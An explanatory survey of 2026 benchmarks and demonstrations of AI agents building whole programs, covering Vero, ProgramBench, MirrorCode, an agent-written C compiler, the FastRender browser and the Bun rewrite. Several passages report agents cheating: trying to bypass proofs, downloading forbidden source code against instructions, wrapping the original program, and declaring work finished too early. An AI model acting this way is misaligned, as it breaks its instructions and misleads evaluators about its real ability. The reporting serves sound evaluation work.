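The strictest specification is a mathematical statement that the finished program must be proved to satisfy. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,705 such statements for 43 projects in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The agent receives the statements and the function signatures, and must write the code and a proof of every statement.

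One example, about a bank, states that for every account number and every ledger, creating an account that does not exist yet gives it a balance of zero. A test would try this with a few account numbers, but a proof covers all of them. The statement mentions only the functions' names, inputs and results, so it does not dictate how the code is written.

Formal statements can still be incomplete. A program that emptied every other customer's account whenever someone opened a new one would satisfy the statement about zero balances. Someone has to notice this and add a statement that the other balances stay the same.

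Ye and colleagues found a milder case, in which agents in five attempts replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one of their own. They proved all 250 statements, compared with 201 when they had to work with the original code. The replacements were correct because no statement required the program to be fast.

Agents had 90 minutes per project. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting fully solved 27 of the 43 projects, compared with eight for Claude Opus 4.8 and two for Claude Sonnet 5. Newer models have since come out, so these results probably understate what AI can do now.

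GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual statements, but only six of its 16 unfinished projects were near misses like those in Zero2Repo, with five or fewer statements left to prove. The unproved statements often depended on the same few missing facts about how the parts of the program work together. The graders also rejected about 14% of the unproved statements because the agent had tried to cheat.

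Lean also offers a better way to find faulty tasks. An agent can submit a proof that no program could satisfy a statement, or that several statements contradict each other. Such a proof is conclusive, while the E2E-SWE audit relied on a language model's judgment. Ye and colleagues used this method to correct several errors that human reviewers had missed. The method cannot detect a statement that can be satisfied but doesn't express what its author meant.

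### Task size and human effort

The five benchmarks from 2026 differ so much that their scores are not comparable:

| Benchmark | Size of a task | Human effort stated | Needed to solve a task | Risk that models remember the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E-SWE | Original project has a median of 7,360 lines | None | Every hidden test | High, because the originals are public |
| Zero2Repo | 80 to 585 hidden tests | None | Every hidden test | High for 11 tasks taken from well-known projects, despite changed names |
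| SWE-AGI | 1,000 to 10,000 lines | Weeks to months | Every hidden test, with repeated submissions | Low for the text of the code, higher for its design |
| ProjDevBench | About ten source files | Students' scores, but no hours | Partial credit | Uncertain, because students may have posted solutions |
| Vero | A median of 65 lines of code and 1,077 of proof, as written by GPT-5.5 | None | A proof of every statement | Low, because no public Lean versions exist |

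Vero's programs are tiny, so its results are better evidence of skill at proving than at building large software. Of these benchmarks, only ProjDevBench has records of people doing the same work. Students averaged 36 points out of 100 on an assignment to build a bookstore management system. That average covers all their submissions, including failed drafts, so it can't be fairly compared with an agent's final score.

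SWE-AGI estimates that its tasks would take an experienced developer "weeks to months". Basic COCOMO gives 2.4 person-months for 1,000 lines of code and 27 for 10,000. For the median E2E-SWE project, it gives about 20 person-months, or 1.6 person-years. As with gotree, these figures are probably too high for an engineer who starts with a finished specification.

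## Rebuilding an existing program from its behaviour

ProgramBench and MirrorCode, two benchmarks from 2026, give an AI agent a program that it can run but not read, along with the instructions for users. The agent must write new code that behaves the same. Running the original lets the agent check cases that even a long specification can miss. For example, the tennis club's rules let members cancel until two hours before play, but they don't settle whether a member with a court at six o'clock can still cancel at exactly four. A programmer copying the club's existing application could make a booking, cancel it at four and see what happens.

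### What a running program settles

A running program defines the correct output for every input, including inputs that its documentation doesn't cover. Test writers can run the original, record its output and require the copy to match, without having to agree on what the program ought to do. Because the tests compare only behaviour, the agent can organise its code in any way, whereas benchmarks such as NL2Repo-Bench have to prescribe function names so that their tests can call the right code.

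The agent still has to think of the inputs. A line of ten typed characters can take about 60 quintillion forms, too many to try. The agent instead reads the documentation to learn which commands and options exist, guesses how they work, and runs the original to check. Yang and colleagues, who made ProgramBench, examined the work of four models in detail and found that between 23% and 34% of the models' actions involved running or inspecting the original.

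A faithful copy must also reproduce the original's faults. If the program rounds a number oddly or misspells an error message, the copy must do the same, even though a programmer building a new product would fix the fault. Both benchmarks use command-line programs, which mostly take typed text and files and print text, so a script can compare the original's output with the copy's character by character.

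### Turning 200 open-source projects into tasks

Yang and colleagues at Meta, Stanford and Harvard built ProgramBench from 200 GitHub projects, nearly all written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The projects range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635. They include small utilities as well as the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. A typical project was about eight years old and had 22 contributors.

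Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of the preparation. For each project, they worked out how to compile the source code, wrote tests for the program, and removed everything from the project folder except the user documentation. At first they deleted the source code in the same environment where they had compiled it, but they often missed leftover files that revealed parts of the code. Yang and colleagues therefore copy only the finished program into a clean environment. They also set its file permissions so that the agent being tested can run it but not read it, which rules out tools that turn a compiled program back into source code.

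The benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. An agent given one general request for a thorough set of tests wrote an average of 28 per program, and six requests on separate topics, such as help pages and configuration files, produced an average of 52. Yang and colleagues got many more by letting the agent read the source code and measure line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during at least one test. The agent then wrote new tests for the lines that no test had reached. About a fifth of the final tests come from the original projects.

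One test for the compression tool zstd compresses a file of random data and runs zstd's integrity check, which should succeed. It then overwrites one byte in the middle of the compressed file and runs the check again, which should now fail.

Many of the agent's first tests checked almost nothing. For example, a program that did nothing would pass a test that only requires it to exit without an error. Yang and colleagues wrote a tool that flags such tests, and the agent revised them. This reduced the share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%, and Yang and colleagues deleted the remaining 3.7%. They also discarded every test that the original program failed or passed only some of the time. Four models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, but their ranking stayed the same.

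The finished tests run 79.7% of the lines in an average program, while the project developers' own tests run 56.8%. But for 12 projects whose developers maintain tests of the whole program's behaviour, the finished tests average 62.2% and the developers' tests average 66.1%. A test can run a line without checking its effect, so a copy could pass every test and still differ from the original.

The agent works alone in a plain scaffold, without internet access, for up to six hours and 1,000 steps. All the tests are hidden, and the agent learns nothing about its score before it submits.

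### The first ProgramBench scores

When Yang and colleagues released the benchmark in May 2026, none of the nine models they had tested had resolved any program, which requires passing all of its hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the programs. Six of the nine models did not reach 95% on any program.

The highest share of programs resolved stayed at zero for about a week. On 11 May, the official leaderboard of Yang and colleagues showed that GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, had resolved one of the 200 programs (0.5%) and almost resolved 13.5%. Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, reported that GPT-5.5 had solved that task at two reasoning settings, in C at one and in Python at the other.

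Scores from different leaderboards are comparable only if the tasks and settings match. Mercor, for instance, runs a 100-task version of Yang and colleagues' 200-task benchmark, and the highest score listed on its leaderboard is 4.3%.

### Are the tasks fair?

The first scores were so low that some readers suspected the tasks were impossible. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post from May 2026, gives the example of seqtk, a tool biologists use to work with sequence data. According to the post, the hidden tests use two seqtk commands that the documentation given to the agent does not mention, including one that finds long runs of the same letter. An agent has no sensible way to discover a command if nothing points to its name.

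Yang and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked all 200 tasks, finding no test that used a command or option missing from the program's documentation. If the post is right about seqtk, their check missed at least one case. One unfair task cannot explain why nine models failed all 200, but several unfair tasks would limit the share that any model could resolve by honest investigation. A model that had memorised seqtk's source code in training could still pass, so tests like these also favour memory over skill.

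A commenter on the post found that the grader ignores about 10% of the tests for one program because the original program fails them. Yang and colleagues meant to discard such tests. The remaining tests may be trivial or repetitive, but none can require an output that the original doesn't produce.

Another commenter asked how people would score, since a score of zero reveals little about AI if good programmers would also score zero. Yang and colleagues did not test people, but they guess that an average task would take a person or a team days, if not weeks or months.

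Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* offers 50 replacement tasks with the same design. Vetto makes such tasks, so it has a reason to find fault with the originals. The problems it lists include duplicate tests and tasks that an agent could exploit. Duplicates distort the percentage of tests passed, because an agent that gets one behaviour right may earn credit for it twenty times. To avoid this, Vetto has five models write tests in up to 15 separate runs, then merges overlapping tests.

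### Why passing 99% of the tests is rarely enough

As with E2E-SWE and Zero2Repo, the all-or-nothing rule gets harder to satisfy as the number of tests grows, and ProgramBench's median is 770. If a copy has the same chance of passing each of them, independently of the others, its chance of passing them all is the chance for one test raised to the power of 770:

| Chance of passing each test | Expected number of failures | Chance of passing all 770 |
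|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.7 | 0.04% |
| 99.9% | 0.8 | 46% |
| 99.99% | 0.08 | 93% |

A copy in the first row would almost certainly count as "almost resolved" but not as resolved, because the 95% threshold allows 38 failures. A model could therefore almost resolve most of the programs but fully resolve hardly any. Cutting its error rate tenfold could raise the share it fully resolves from near zero to almost half.

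Real failures tend to cluster, however, which changes the result a great deal. Suppose the 770 tests fall into 77 groups of ten, and each group has a 99% chance of passing as a whole and otherwise fails as a whole. The copy still passes 99% of its tests on average, but its chance of passing all of them is 0.99^77, or 46%, instead of the 0.04% for independent failures. Tests also differ in difficulty. A copy may be certain to pass 760 of them and have an even chance on the last ten, so the average is a poor guide to its chance of passing them all.

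*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) shows the same effect on web applications. In this benchmark from the coding platform Replit, an agent builds 17 products through 241 successive feature requests. A browser agent then works through 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product, and a product counts as working only if all its plans pass. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of their attempts. If failures were independent, a model that passed 98% of the plans would pass all 32 about 52% of the time. The observed 65% is higher, as one would expect if failures come in clusters, although the number of plans varies by product.

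One commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objected to the threshold because any benchmark looks harder, and then seems to be solved more suddenly, if one wrong answer out of many counts as total failure. The commenter wanted to see the full distribution of test results. Yang and colleagues publish the percentage of tests passed but recommend using it only to compare models. A single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and the percentage does not reliably show how much of the program works.

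### MirrorCode's visible tests and large budgets

Epoch AI developed MirrorCode with the evaluation group METR. The benchmark has 25 programs, including Unix utilities, tools for biologists, compression programs and interpreters for small languages. As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program as often as it likes, but it cannot see the source code or use the internet. It also cannot use external libraries.

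The main difference is that MirrorCode's agent can see most of the tests. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, taken from the original project, real data and inputs written with the help of language models. The agent can use a tool to run the visible tests repeatedly and see the results before it submits its code.

An agent could pass visible tests by storing their expected outputs and printing them on request, without writing a program that does any real work. To prevent this, Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average. A task counts as solved only if the program's output exactly matches the original's on every test, visible and hidden.

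Epoch AI's best-known result is for gotree, the 16,000-line toolkit for biologists that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild. According to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing one for a rarely used date-editing command. Under MirrorCode's rule this counts as a failure, although a biologist would probably never notice.

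In another run, an agent worked for 19 days without human help on one of the largest programs, at a cost of $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* also reports that no model had completed any of the large programs, so this agent presumably did not finish either.

The Decoder reports the first overall scores, from June 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%. All three models reliably rebuilt small programs, such as one that generates identification codes. When a model failed a task, it typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

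The three models in these results are now several releases old, and the current leaderboard uses a harder set of tasks. It drops the small programs and keeps 15 medium and large ones. The agent must write each program in two languages, usually Go, which is widely used, and Ada, which has much less public code. A model gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with a limit of seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. Epoch AI warns that leaderboard scores are not directly comparable with the first results. A model that scored 56% in June would probably score lower on the leaderboard because it could no longer earn credit for the small programs.

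### Why the two benchmarks gave opposite impressions

Claude Opus 4.7 resolved none of ProgramBench's programs and solved 56% of MirrorCode's tasks, although both benchmarks require every test to pass. Several differences in their design could account for this:

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two thirds |
| Limits on each attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | First results: usually 1 billion tokens, with no time limit. Leaderboard: 10 billion tokens and 7 days |
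| Programming language | The agent's choice | Set by the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7's first score | 0% | 56% |

Opus 4.7 cost $3.81 per program on ProgramBench, and the gotree run cost about 66 times as much. But a longer time limit on ProgramBench would have done little to close the gap, because in 98.1% of the runs the agent submitted its work before it ran out of time or steps. GPT-5.4, for example, typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single step and submitted after about 16 calls to the model, at a cost of 33 cents.

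Higher spending did not guarantee a better score either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 per program, seven times as much as Opus 4.7, but "almost resolved" about half as many programs.

The visible tests are a better explanation, partly because they give the agent a reason to use its budget. A MirrorCode agent that is ready to stop can run the tests and may find that 150 of them fail, which shows that work remains and where to start. A ProgramBench agent could get similar information by inventing inputs and comparing its program's output with the original's, but it has to decide for itself when it has checked enough.

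Visible tests also make the all-or-nothing rule easier to satisfy. Suppose 34% of 770 tests, or about 262, are hidden, and an agent repairs its program until it passes all the visible ones. If the program has a 99.9% chance of passing each hidden test, its chance of passing every test is 77%, compared with 46% if all 770 were hidden. With a 99% chance per test, the figures are 7% and 0.04%. The advantage is probably larger than this, since a repair that makes a visible test pass often fixes hidden tests of the same function.

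Program size matters less than one might expect. The models did worse on large programs on both benchmarks, and ProgramBench contains some enormous ones. But gotree is almost twice as long as ProgramBench's median program, and the nine models also failed to resolve programs of only a few hundred or a few thousand lines. Size affects MirrorCode's average mainly because its first results included small programs that all the tested models could rebuild.

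Selection probably contributed as well. Epoch AI chose programs where it was confident that the agent had enough information to succeed. Yang and colleagues accepted any behaviour that the original produces consistently, arguing that people can't agree on which details matter. The eighth decimal place doesn't matter in most programs, but it may in one that calculates a satellite's path.

Neither set of scores shows how much each difference contributed. Researchers could measure this by giving one model the same programs with and without visible tests, at several budgets. Until then, the safest reading of the first results is that Opus 4.7 could often complete a program when it received test results as it worked, but stopped too early or missed details without them.

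### How much the models remember

Every ProgramBench program is public, and MirrorCode also uses open-source programs, so the models have probably seen much of the original code in training. An agent might recognise a program from its help page and write the code it remembers.

To test for this, Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment but forbade the agent to use the original program's language. If the models had mostly been reproducing memorised code, all of them should have done worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did score noticeably lower, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other four hardly changed. The rule raised the share of runs in which agents used Python from 36% to 51%, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it steered some models to a language that suited them better.

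However, the experiment is a weak test of memory. In half of the original runs, the agents had already chosen a different language, so the rule didn't affect those runs. A model can also remember how a program works and rewrite it in another language, as it could in SWE-AGI's tasks. The two Claude models might have done worse because they could make less use of memorised code, or because they write worse code in their second choice of language.

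Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, though it does not rule out some effect. Such a screen may also miss cases where a model has learned a program's design but cannot reproduce its exact text.

Epoch AI also keeps three of the 25 programs private, which stops AI companies from training on those tasks or on published solutions to them. This gives less protection against a model having memorised the original code if that code is public.

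Vetto argues that having seen a program's source code may help a model less than people fear. It compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that language models that learn a fact in one direction often cannot recall it in the other. A model that has read the code may likewise be unable to work back to it from the program's behaviour. The analogy is incomplete, though, because the documentation or help page often reveals which program it is, and a model that recognises the name can try to recall the code directly.

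### What agents do with internet access

Agents can also look up the source code. In early trials, Yang and colleagues gave them internet access, and Claude Opus 4.5 identified a journal-keeping program, found its repository on GitHub and downloaded the code. In other trials, an agent submitted the original program wrapped in a thin layer of new code.

Yang and colleagues then measured how often this happened. They gave four models full internet access, told them not to look up the source code, and had nine language-model judges review the record of each attempt. An attempt counted as cheating if at least five judges agreed that it was. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated in 36% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 in 21%, Gemini 3 Flash in 20% and GPT-5 mini in 1%.

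For the first three models, between 79% and 95% of the violations involved looking up source code. Some agents downloaded it from GitHub, while others installed the program through a package manager, a tool for fetching software, and read the files that came with it. GPT-5 mini's low rate may be due to how little work it did rather than to honesty, since it made only about 15 calls per program on the main benchmark.

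The percentages also depend on what counts as cheating. For the three models with high rates, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of several general-purpose libraries that happened to be on its computer, but not the code of the program it was copying. Five judges called this cheating and four did not.

Yang and colleagues decided they could not police this reliably, so they cut off internet access for the main benchmark. The cheating rates therefore do not apply to its published scores. As a further precaution, the grading software deletes any copy of the original program before it runs the tests.

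MirrorCode has similar protections. Epoch AI copies the agent's code to a separate environment without the original program, runs it there and compares the output. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded against the current version. This is better evidence that the protections work than an absence of cheating in ordinary runs, but newer models might find a way to cheat.

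### Whether teams of agents do better

Both benchmarks normally use a single agent. Yang and colleagues made this choice because teams of agents had shown no consistent advantage over well-tuned single agents on SWE-bench. They suggested using ProgramBench to look for such an advantage, since rebuilding a whole program offers more work to divide than fixing a single fault. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes both single-agent and multi-agent versions of ProgramBench.

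Different agents could work on the 40 commands of a program like gotree at the same time, but they would first have to agree on the code the commands share, such as the part that reads input files. If they got that code wrong, they would all build on the same mistake. Splitting up the work would mainly save time, and ProgramBench's agents usually had time left.

A second agent might help more as a tester, since so many agents submitted programs that they had wrongly judged to be finished. A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* proposed a grading method in which one model would write the copy and another, with access to both programs' code, would search for an input on which the two programs differ. The models would take turns until the tester found no more differences or the first model ran out of attempts. A team of agents working on the benchmark could divide the work the same way,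 but its tester could only run the original, not read its code.

Any comparison between a team of agents and a single agent would have to hold the total budget constant, for example by comparing ten agents that each spend $4 with one agent that spends $40. Otherwise, a better result from the team could come from the extra spending alone.

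## Large systems built in single demonstrations

Some companies and individual programmers have used agents to build systems, including a C compiler and two web browsers, that are far larger than most benchmark tasks. These systems have between 100,000 and more than a million lines of code, while the median ProgramBench program has 8,635. Benchmarks seldom attempt work on this scale, partly because of the cost. The compiler cost about $20,000 to build, and at that price, testing nine models on 200 tasks would cost $36 million.

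In projects like these, somebody chooses one ambitious goal, spends heavily on it and reports the result. Such demonstrations can show that something is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it would succeed. The person in charge can change the task partway through by adding tests or rewriting the instructions when the agents get stuck. There is often only one full run, and people rarely publish failed projects. The builders usually judge the result themselves, and many of them work for the company that sells the model or the tool.

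### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a February 2026 experiment at Anthropic in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access, and the compiler uses no outside code except Rust's standard library.

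No agent was in charge of the others. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, named after the task, in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, which records changes to the code, forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work with the other agents' changes and deleted the file, and a new session started. New sessions had no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep notes on the state of the project.

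This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could fix a different one. But the agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is a single huge job. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it failed, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow down the faulty ones. The agents could then repair different files at the same time.

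The agents worked without supervision, but Carlini worked throughout the project too, mostly on tests and other feedback for them. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this. Carlini also specified parts of the design, such as the general form in which the compiler should represent a program while optimising it. The post does not give the number of hours Carlini spent.

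The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, as well as FFmpeg, SQLite and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it cannot yet replace GCC and still depends on it in places. Linux needs 16-bit code of at most 32 kilobytes to start on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that step. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a program that runs, were still faulty, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video. The code it generates is also less efficient than what GCC produces with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but had limited success, because repairs often broke something else.

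Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same goal, so this project is closer to a benchmark than most demonstrations are. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

Carlini calls the compiler a "clean-room implementation" because the agents were offline. The term usually means that the programmers have never seen the original code. GCC's code has been public for decades, and Claude probably saw much of it in training, along with the code of other compilers.

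Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed. Lattner argued that AI now automates the implementation of software, which makes design and long-term maintenance more important. The experiment fits that view, since the general structure of a C compiler is well known and Carlini had specified part of it.

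### FastRender's own code and borrowed code

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, published an experimental web browser called FastRender. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked on it for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, put the figure at more than three million lines and described the rendering engine, which turns a page's code into an image, as "from-scratch". He also called the result very far from production software, according to The Hans India's *AI Builds a Web Browser in a Week*.

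Buntz (2026) explains in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* that the total of 3.16 million lines includes other people's code, test data, the agents' working notes and generated documentation. Lin's figure of over a million is therefore a better guide to how much code the agents wrote.

Truell listed six parts of the engine as built from scratch. Outside code was involved in all six:

| Part | Outside code in FastRender |
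|---|---|
| Reading HTML, the code that gives a page's content | html5ever, from the Servo browser project |
| Applying CSS, the rules for a page's appearance | cssparser, also from Servo, which reads the rules |
| Layout | Taffy, for two of the layout methods |
| Arranging letters into text | HarfBuzz |
| Drawing | Skia |
| Running JavaScript, the language of interactive pages | QuickJS, alongside an unfinished engine by the agents |

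FastRender was not built "from scratch", because it uses existing libraries. The commenter nindalf pointed out on Hacker News that some of them come from Servo. Those libraries, html5ever and cssparser, only read a page's code, and an engine must then work out where everything goes and draw it, so nindalf's conclusion that FastRender was just Servo "with extra steps" goes too far. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) considers HarfBuzz and Skia obvious choices for a new browser but thinks Taffy may go against the project's aim, because it does some of the layout work that the agents were supposed to do.

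Lin told Willison that the agents had picked nearly all of these libraries themselves. One agent needed a JavaScript engine while others were still writing one, so it added QuickJS and planned to remove it later. In a fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin attributed the borrowed code to an oversight in the instructions, which had asked for a browser from scratch without saying which libraries were off limits. The instructions for a later run named the forbidden libraries, which corrected the problem.

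It was also unclear at first whether FastRender worked. The blog emsh.cat reported that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the previous 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. Cursor then repaired the code and added instructions, and Willison built and ran it (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). When Lin demonstrated it a few days later, it displayed Wikipedia, CNN and a GitHub page slowly but usably, with JavaScript switched off.

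Cursor deliberately accepted some broken versions to avoid delays. When it required every change to be free of errors, a single typo could hold up the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin therefore let the agents save code with small errors, which other agents usually fixed soon afterwards. Lin thinks such a system needs a separate, repaired version for release, but Cursor evidently did not have one ready when it announced the browser.

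### Judging FastRender's design

Buntz reports that Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, called FastRender's code "a tangle of spaghetti" with a design that could never support a real web engine. Terzian gave an example on Hacker News, posting as polyglotfacto. The HTML standard sets the order in which a browser runs a page's scripts and redraws the screen. After each redraw, the browser must run certain small jobs that the scripts have left waiting. According to Terzian, FastRender treats redrawing as a special case outside these rules, so it does not follow the standard.

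An error like this can go unnoticed when a browser displays simple pages, and it would have no visible effect with JavaScript switched off. It would matter later because many interactive pages depend on that order. Terzian supports using AI to write browser engines, but only if people design the architecture and review the work. Terzian wrote that AI cannot write a browser engine or any other complex software without supervision.

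Cursor accepts part of this criticism. Lin writes that an early version, which lacked JavaScript, had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, and blames the instructions. Lin also says that Cursor built FastRender to study how large numbers of agents work together and never intended it for outside use. That makes the browser's faults more excusable but limits what the project shows about building a usable one.

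The only person-year estimate for FastRender comes from Software Improvement Group, a company that sells code analysis. In its *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), Werner Heijstek estimates that a code base of this size would take about 110 person-years to write at average productivity for Rust. The code scores 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability in the same analysis, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the company has measured. At that level, a change takes about four times as long as in a well-built system.

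The 110 person-years is an estimate for writing that amount of code, and a browser with the same abilities might need much less. The analysis describes FastRender as having over three million lines and does not specify whether the estimate excludes borrowed code. A basic browser can be built with far less code. A programmer who posts as embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity around FastRender, spent three days directing a single agent to build one. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the resulting browser has 20,000 lines and displays HTML and CSS. It uses no outside Rust libraries, but it relies on the operating system to draw text and images.

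If FastRender's 3.16 million lines count as 110 person-years of work, the small browser's 20,000 lines count as about 0.7. FastRender attempts much more, including its own JavaScript engine, but the difference in what the two browsers could do in January 2026 seems unlikely to represent 109 person-years of work.

### Greenblatt's two unnamed projects

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to get AI to complete two very large software projects almost by itself. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering), he estimates that each project would take 3 to 30 person-years. The AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them.

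The larger numbers are for the whole projects, neither of which the AI finished. A year of useful work would be a third of a three-year project, and three months would be less than 1% of a thirty-year one. One result beat or nearly beat a large closed-source program in some respects but was worse in others, with bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. Both had low code quality.

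Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, how to measure progress and which tools to use, and has reused much of it for other tasks. The AI also needed reminders while it worked, because it tended to declare itself finished too early, forget its priorities and leave its code untidy despite instructions to clean it up. Greenblatt expects 15 minutes of human advice per day of work would help a lot, because many of the mistakes were obvious to someone who hardly knew the project.

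Readers can check very little of this. Greenblatt chose not to name the projects, so nobody else can run the programs, compare them with competing programs or make another estimate of the effort. The ranges are also one person's judgment, and the estimate for the whole projects spans a factor of ten. However, Greenblatt ran the projects several times with different prompts and scaffold settings and got similar results, evidence that most demonstrations lack. The account also includes many failures, and Greenblatt was not selling the model or the scaffold.

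Redwood Research attributes the AI's progress to the type of task. The AI can write a set of tests and then improve its program against them for as long as the budget lasts. Poor decisions do less damage on such tasks because the tests eventually expose them. Greenblatt therefore argues that AI's time horizon is much longer on these tasks than on others. When Greenblatt gave the AI a research task that depended more on finding good ideas, it made between a few days' and slightly over a week's worth of progress.

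### Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust in May 2026. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, and by 2026 it had 535,496 lines of Zig. Users kept running into crashes and memory leaks. Rust prevents many such faults because its compiler rejects most code that could use memory after releasing it. Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for the translation. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025.

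Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each new file, and two others checked it for mistakes without having seen the first agent's reasoning. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

The agents translated the code in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it worked yet. They spent most of the remaining time fixing compilation errors and failing tests. Sumner checked their output for most of the 11 days and, when something went wrong, usually had Claude change the agents' procedure instead of fixing the code by hand.

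Bun's tests were the project's great advantage. They were written in TypeScript, a language based on JavaScript, so they worked on the new version without changes. They made almost 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux. Sumner merged the new code only after it had passed every test on six platforms, and he reports that nobody deleted or skipped any tests.

Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but works differently. For example, one line added a file to a list and checked the result. In Zig, the file was always added. Rust removes this kind of check from the version that users receive, which also removed the step that added the file. As a result, some developers' pages stopped updating properly as they edited them, although the programmers' own test version worked. However, the new release also fixes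 128 bugs that remained in the last Zig version.

At Anthropic's public prices, using the model would have cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or three person-years. This estimate deserves more weight than most because Sumner wrote the original and had translated a large program by hand before. The basic COCOMO formula gives about 147 person-years for the same number of lines. Both figures leave out the work that followed the merge, including 11 rounds of AI security review, and Sumner has not published the hours that people spent on it.

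Anthropic released the new version to users as part of Claude Code on 17 June 2026. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed, and Willison (2026) confirmed that the released program contains the new version. Anthropic owns both products, so an outside customer did not choose the software on its merits. But a serious fault would have affected a great many paying users.

### A browser built without technical advice

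*AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes the first seven weeks of SWB, another web browser, which the programmer Senko Rašić asked Claude to build in October 2026. Claude could use general libraries, such as those for decoding images, but had to write everything specific to browsers, including the JavaScript engine. Cursor had learned to state such rules explicitly only after the agents building FastRender had borrowed existing code.

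Rašić told Claude which websites the browser should handle, such as the BBC, Wikipedia and GitHub, and left every technical decision to it. When Claude asked a technical question anyway, it recommended an answer, which Rašić always accepted. Rašić does not know Rust and has never looked at the code.

Claude checked its work without help by writing small test pages and opening them in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome, then copied Chromium's behaviour. On a BBC page, all 2,745 elements are within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. Chromium's behaviour gave Claude the same kind of information that ProgramBench and MirrorCode give an agent, except that Chromium's code is public and only Rašić's rules kept Claude from copying it.

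By 20 November, SWB had about 400,000 lines of Rust and another 500,000 lines of tests. Rašić uses it regularly to read websites and open unfamiliar links, but it cannot yet handle complicated web applications. The work used the spare capacity of a $100-a-month subscription and would have cost between $7,000 and $10,000 at API prices. FastRender probably cost several million dollars, according to a rough estimate cited by Software Improvement Group.

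SWB is evidence against Terzian's prediction that AI could not write a browser engine without supervision, but it does not disprove it. Terzian objected mainly to FastRender's design, and someone who cannot read the code cannot tell whether SWB's design is better. Rašić has had no trouble extending SWB so far, which is encouraging, but browsers have to be maintained for much longer than seven weeks. Security is a larger uncertainty, because browsers run code from strangers, and a browser that places every image correctly could still let a malicious page take over the computer.

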